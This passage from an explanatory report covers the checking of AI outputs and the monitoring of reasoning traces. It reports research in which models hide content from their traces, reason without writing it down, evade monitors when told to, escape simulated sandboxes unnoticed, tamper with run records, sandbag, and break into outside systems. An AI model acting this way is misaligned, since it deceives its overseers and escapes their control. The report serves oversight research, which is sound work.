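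Developers sometimes accept the risk of using the same model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer as a check on outputs that complements trace monitoring. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The reviewer and the code-writing system are both part of the same Codex model. Positive reactions show that the reviewer's comments are useful, but they don't reveal bugs that both systems missed.

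### Twenty steps with one final check

In the earlier example, a model got each of 20 steps wrong 2% of the time, so about 67% of its runs had no errors. Suppose that any error makes the answer wrong, and that the only check comes at the end. With the same accuracy as before, the checker rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, and the model starts again after a rejection.

The probability that a run produces a right answer and passes the check is 0.668 × 0.95 = 0.634, and the probability that it produces a wrong answer and still passes is 0.332 × 0.20 = 0.066. Just over 70% of runs therefore pass, and about 90.5% of accepted answers are right. Each accepted answer takes an average of 1/0.70, or about 1.43, full runs.

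| | A check after every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are right | 92% | 90.5% |
| Steps written per accepted answer | 21 to 22 | 28 to 29 |
| Checks per accepted answer | 21 to 22 | 1.43 |
| When the checker can catch an error | Before the next step | After all 20 steps |
| What a rejection identifies | The step | The run, unless the checker also finds the fault |

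Checking only the finished output gives nearly the same accuracy as the step gate, and would match it if the final checker caught 83% of wrong answers. It requires a third more writing but far fewer checks, although each check covers the whole output.

The gap widens for a less reliable model. If each step goes wrong 10% of the time, only 12% of unchecked runs are right. A step gate raises this to 63% and requires about 23 steps. With a final check, only 40% of accepted answers are right, and each takes 3.4 full runs on average. Most runs are wrong, so a checker that catches 80% of wrong answers still accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

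If the model repeats the same mistakes on every attempt, the advantage almost disappears. With up to three reruns and a checker that repeats its verdicts, about 67% of questions get a right answer, 7% get a wrong one and 27% go to a person. If the checker makes a new judgment each time, 20% get a wrong answer and 14% go to a person. These figures are within two percentage points of the step gate's results.

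Real checkers don't have an 80% and 5% split, and the way they err affects the outcome. *Checking the Checkers* gives measured rates for two checkers of maths answers. Here is what they would do with the original 20-step model:

| Final checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right | Runs per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 20% | 5% | 90.5% | 1.43 |
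| A language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 83% | 1.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 98% | 2.4 |

If reruns take little compute and errors vary from run to run, a checker that rejects too much is much better than one that accepts too much. But the 2.0% for AceMath comes from errors that researchers inserted into responses. *RTLReviewBench* found that its reviewers looked safer on artificial bugs than on real ones.

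A checker may also have different error rates for single steps and finished answers. A final checker has hindsight, which raised the ProcessBench score of Zhang and colleagues' checker by 16 points. But a checker that gives one verdict on a long argument can miss a single bad step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared a system that checked finished proofs one step at a time with three that judged them as a whole. The step-level system found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of 11 valid ones. The others repeatedly approved some invalid proofs and rejected some valid ones over gaps that weren't there. The sample of 21 proofs is small, but the result suggests that a developer can get some of the accuracy of stepwise checking without pausing the model.

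### When to check only at the end

A final check is the better choice when the result is much easier to verify than to produce. For example, a checker can tell whether a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules without seeing the steps that led to it. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on such puzzles and on mathematics. Gains were smaller on questions that depend on factual knowledge, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model it is checking.

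Checking only the finished output also suits short or cheap runs, which are easy to restart, and models that rarely fail. Sometimes it is the only option, because the provider hides the trace or the model reasons in vectors. A reviewer who wants only a correct answer to the placebo question could reasonably ask a model from another family to find the supporting sentence in the paper, then read that sentence themselves.

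A final check comes too late for an agent whose actions are hard to undo. It is also inefficient for long tasks in which an early error wastes all the work that follows.

Even an accurate verdict on one output won't show a reviewer whether the user's "I doubt it" swayed the answer. A cue test, which compares answers given with and without the remark, would show that, but the reviewer would need a record of the steps to find where the remark entered the reasoning.

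## Testing again when the model changes

A design passes its tests with a particular model. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that answers the placebo question, and a cue test has shown that the tool's trace mentions "I doubt it" whenever that remark changes the answer. If the provider then replaces the model, the tool still shows its steps, but the test result applies to the old model.

Further training of the same model can have a similar effect. Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for writing shorter traces, not for hiding its reasoning. Another model rated each trace from 0 to 4 on how much of the reasoning it contained and from 0 to 4 on how readable it was. The trace's score was the square root of the two ratings multiplied together, so a perfectly readable trace (4) that left out most of the reasoning (1) would score 2. On graduate-level science questions, the average score fell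 from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 rounds of training and to 3.48 after 200.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, expected problems of this kind. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the means of overseeing AI might erode. By December the institute had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

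Three measurements are worth repeating for every new model: how much it can do without writing out its reasoning, how far it can shape its reasoning trace on request, and how well an observer can predict its behaviour from the trace.

### Ability without written reasoning

Traces are most trustworthy on problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and these problems differ from model to model. To find where they begin, a tester gives the model harder and harder problems and makes it answer each one immediately. Researchers often express the result as the time a person would need for the hardest problems the model can still solve this way.

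AISI did this with competition mathematics. According to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The best of the earlier models could do this only for problems of about six minutes. When an earlier model solved a 20-minute problem, an inspector could therefore expect to find some of its reasoning on the page, but can't assume this with Astra.

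The 40 minutes is an estimate, and it may be too high. OpenAI published an earlier AISI measurement in Astra's system card, along with the institute's warning that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for that test. Using newly written problems would reduce the risk that the model had already seen them.

A limit measured in mathematics doesn't carry over to medical papers or contracts, so a developer should also run the system's own tasks with written reasoning switched off. If the new model still gives the same answers, the trace may no longer be necessary, and earlier evidence that relied on the trace being necessary no longer applies. Outsiders couldn't run this test on Astra at launch because OpenAI did not release the setting that lets it answer without reasoning.

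### Control over the trace

A model that can leave something out of its trace when a user asks might also be able to do so for its own reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, tested this ability on 13 models. The researchers made more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing benchmarks and adding an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. They scored models by the share of traces that followed the instruction.

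The models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised their scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

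Six months later, OpenAI published these figures for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens in Astra's system card:

| Model | Traces successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Comparing traces of similar length matters because short traces are easier to control and Astra writes shorter ones. The comparison may still understate the change, since Astra can do more in 1,000 tokens than its predecessors could. The March range isn't directly comparable with these figures because it covers traces of all lengths.

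The March result was accurate for the models OpenAI tested, but the researchers said they didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. They described the test as an early warning. The change in Astra is public because OpenAI promised to publish the result with each new leading model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Early evidence also suggested that control could change with training. In April, METR (2026) reported that fine-tuning models on one set of instructions about their traces raised their scores on OpenAI's test by an average of 5.9%. Those instructions overlap a little with the ones in OpenAI's test, but the gain was still 5.0% after METR removed the most similar type. METR didn't establish what this would mean for agents or long conversations.

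AISI found the same trend in its own tests. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still had trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. Ifeng adds that the models were explicitly told to do this in the tests, and that AISI gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

Astra had more control over its trace, but asking it to be easier to monitor didn't help monitors catch more cheating in a test of cheating on tasks. Monitors did catch less when the prompt asked it to be harder to monitor. A developer therefore can't count on an instruction to make a new model write down reasoning it would otherwise leave out.

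### Predicting behaviour from the trace

The first two measurements are indirect, because a model that can reason silently or edit its trace may rarely do either. The direct test is whether an observer who reads the trace can tell what the model did, and Astra also did worse on this. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's trace supports monitoring. Monitors that could see the actions as well as the trace also did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol at most output lengths. That result matters more in practice because OpenAI uses this kind of monitor on Astra in deployment.

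OpenAI ran two groups of tests on Astra. In the first, it let the model behave normally. In the second, it instructed or encouraged the model to avoid detection, and the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also concluded that if Astra secretly tried to underperform on a test, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably.

In its safety overview, OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from the second group, and that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. When researchers asked Astra to solve an extra mathematics problem unnoticed, it could solve the problem, but a monitor with access to everything always detected this. OpenAI suggests from this result that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

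This is reassuring about long, complicated schemes, but it has two weaknesses. First, as Korbak and colleagues conceded in 2025, a model can write out the harmless part of a plan and leave out the incriminating part, so even when a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning may not reveal the scheme. Second, as models get better at working without written reasoning, the set of tasks that need little of it grows. If AISI's estimate is right, that set grew a great deal with Astra.

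When a trace becomes less informative, an inspector can fall back on what the model does. AISI tested this fallback by having models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Ifeng reports, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

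Those percentages exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs across the study. If it refused at the same rate in the least protected sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

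OpenAI, by contrast, had found Astra easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone. The two organisations tested different models on different tasks, and their disagreement is a good reason for developers to measure how easily a model can be monitored in the setting where they will use it.

Other developers have reported similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs. But the agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had altered its recorded reasoning.

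### Running the comparison

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of its runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Good results in such tests are weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to say that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

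A tester also needs to know that the test can detect the problem. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations, checked this by including simple models trained to write misleading traces, and the evaluations identified them. In April 2026 Guan and colleagues released most of the data sets and the scoring code, so outsiders can run the same tests on an old model and its replacement.

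Comparing two models takes more cases than one might expect. Suppose a monitor caught 90% of the old model's misbehaviour and catches 80% of the new model's. With 100 cases from each, the standard errors are

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 points and √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points

which gives a standard error of 5 points for the difference. The drop of 10 points is twice that, so the test would only just detect it. With 20 cases from each model, the standard error is about 11 points, and a drop of that size would look like chance. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, collecting 100 cases takes about 10,000 runs.

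The tester should use the same monitor for both models, because a better monitor could hide a decline in the traces. A second comparison using the newest monitor then shows how well the oversight would work in practice. It helps to record the worst trace for each question as well as the average. Anwar and colleagues took the lowest score among four traces, since a model with good traces on average can still produce some from which an inspector can learn very little.

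### Why traces are getting less informative

OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to a jump in general ability, not to direct training pressure on the traces or changes in architecture. There was certainly a jump, since Raschka notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, while Sol scored 7.8%.

The company looked for causes more systematically in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November. The researchers studied four parts of a model's development and their effect on two stand-ins for monitorability, ability without written reasoning and control over the trace:

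| What changes | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text) | Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes also improve reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Training data written by other models | Can increase control over the trace |

The measure of pretraining in the first row is perplexity. If a model gives the correct next tokens in a text of *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

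perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability is always one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better, and reducing it is the main aim of pretraining.

Lower perplexity would plausibly help a model reason without writing out its steps, because people often leave out their own working. A textbook may go straight from a problem to its result, and a model can predict that result with confidence only if it can compute or recall it within the available forward passes. Learning to predict such text well therefore means learning to do more in each pass.

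In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that a pretrained model's perplexity correlates strongly with what it can do after further training without writing out its reasoning. They call on every leading company to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models doesn't establish that perplexity alone is responsible, because newer models differ in many other ways, but it could help a developer predict a problem before the later, more specialised stages of training begin.

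OpenAI's November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control over the trace is harder to reconcile with the company's March result, in which control fell sharply as OLMo-3-7B went through reinforcement learning. Both can be true, since the effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. But a developer who relied on the March result to predict the effect of more training could have got the direction wrong.

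OpenAI calls both stand-ins imperfect but still expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as companies scale up to more intelligent systems. Monitorability is a core part of OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), so a decline weakens them even if the model has done nothing wrong.

Critics doubt that general ability explains all of Astra's decline. The change was larger than the earlier trend suggested, and nobody seems to have predicted its size. Pretraining text may also now include many descriptions of how companies read traces. The November results complicate OpenAI's explanation too, because better pretraining, some architectures and more reinforcement learning are also ways of making a model more capable. Attributing the decline to ability doesn't tell a developer which of these to change. The developer may be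 able to reverse the decline if a particular choice in training or design caused it, but perhaps not if every way of improving a model has the same effect. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can undo the increase in control in future models.

The sharpest dispute is about recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before each token. A day before Astra's release, the AI critic Gary Marcus responded to news reports of the technique in *Red Alert* (2026). He warned that such methods might make monitoring difficult or impossible, and argued that better monitoring might have prevented an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little recurrence and that this has had minimal effect on monitoring so far. Raschka questions whether the technique is linked to hidden reasoning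 at all.

OpenAI found in November that some architectural changes help models reason without writing out their steps. This makes the concern reasonable, but it doesn't show that recurrence had much effect in Astra. The best evidence would come from comparing two models trained on the same data to the same perplexity, one with recurrence and one without. If the recurrent model could do much more without writing out its steps, the difference would be due to the architecture.

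Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company is gradually losing its ability to rely on monitoring traces. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, he has also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. Constantin adds that under the EU's code of practice for AI models, companies file such a report with the EU's AI Office.

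AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

### Translating internal activity into text

If a model stops writing down its reasons, an inspector could try to read them from its internal states. One method trains a second model to put those states into words. Software copies a vector from one of the first model's layers into the second model's input, in place of an ordinary token, and the second model describes what the vector represents or answers a question about it. For the placebo question, an inspector might ask the second model whether the first model represented the user's doubt when it chose its answer, even though the trace never mentioned that doubt.

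According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing moving beyond trace monitoring. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says the options it is investigating include methods that monitor a model's internal activity.

A fluent translation can be wrong in the same way as a fluent trace, because a model writes it too. The translator may produce a likely description from general knowledge of how models behave, or from whatever the vector contains about the surrounding text, without identifying what influenced the answer.

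A cue test can help here too. The tester counts how often the translation reports the influence of "I doubt it" when that remark changed the answer. The tester also has to count how often the translation reports that influence in runs without the remark, because a translator that always reported it would otherwise get a perfect score. In a stronger test, the tester weakens the part of the internal state that the translation describes and checks whether the answer changes.

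These results also stop applying when the model changes. A new model has different internal states, so the developer has to adapt or retrain the translator and test it again. Comparing the trace with the translation is still useful in the meantime, because a disagreement gives the inspector a reason to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if the translator can pick up the contents of the trace from the vector.

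### Accountability without readable reasons

Unreadable reasoning also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible when a system causes harm. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it. They point to several incidents in 2026. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini got out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

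The police tip shows why reasons matter. A person who sends a false tip is usually guilty of a crime only if they knew it was false. An AI agent isn't a defendant, but similar questions bear on the responsibility of the company behind it. The agent may have believed the tip, mistaken a real police address for part of a simulation, or known the tip was false and sent it because that helped with its task. The message would be the same in each case, but a reliable record of the agent's reasoning could show which one happened and whether the company had warning signs it should have acted on.

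Even when a system's reasoning is unreadable, the law can make the company liable for damage whatever the system's reasons were, and a log of actions can establish what happened. But that liability rule doesn't help a court tell an unforeseeable accident from a known fault, or decide what the company should have to fix. A readable trace can also mislead a court if nobody has tested whether such traces are faithful.

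An investigator would therefore need access to the trace, the version of the model that caused the harm, and the settings it was running under. They could then use cue tests and edits to the trace to check whether that model's written reasons usually matched its behaviour. The same tests on its successor could give a different result.
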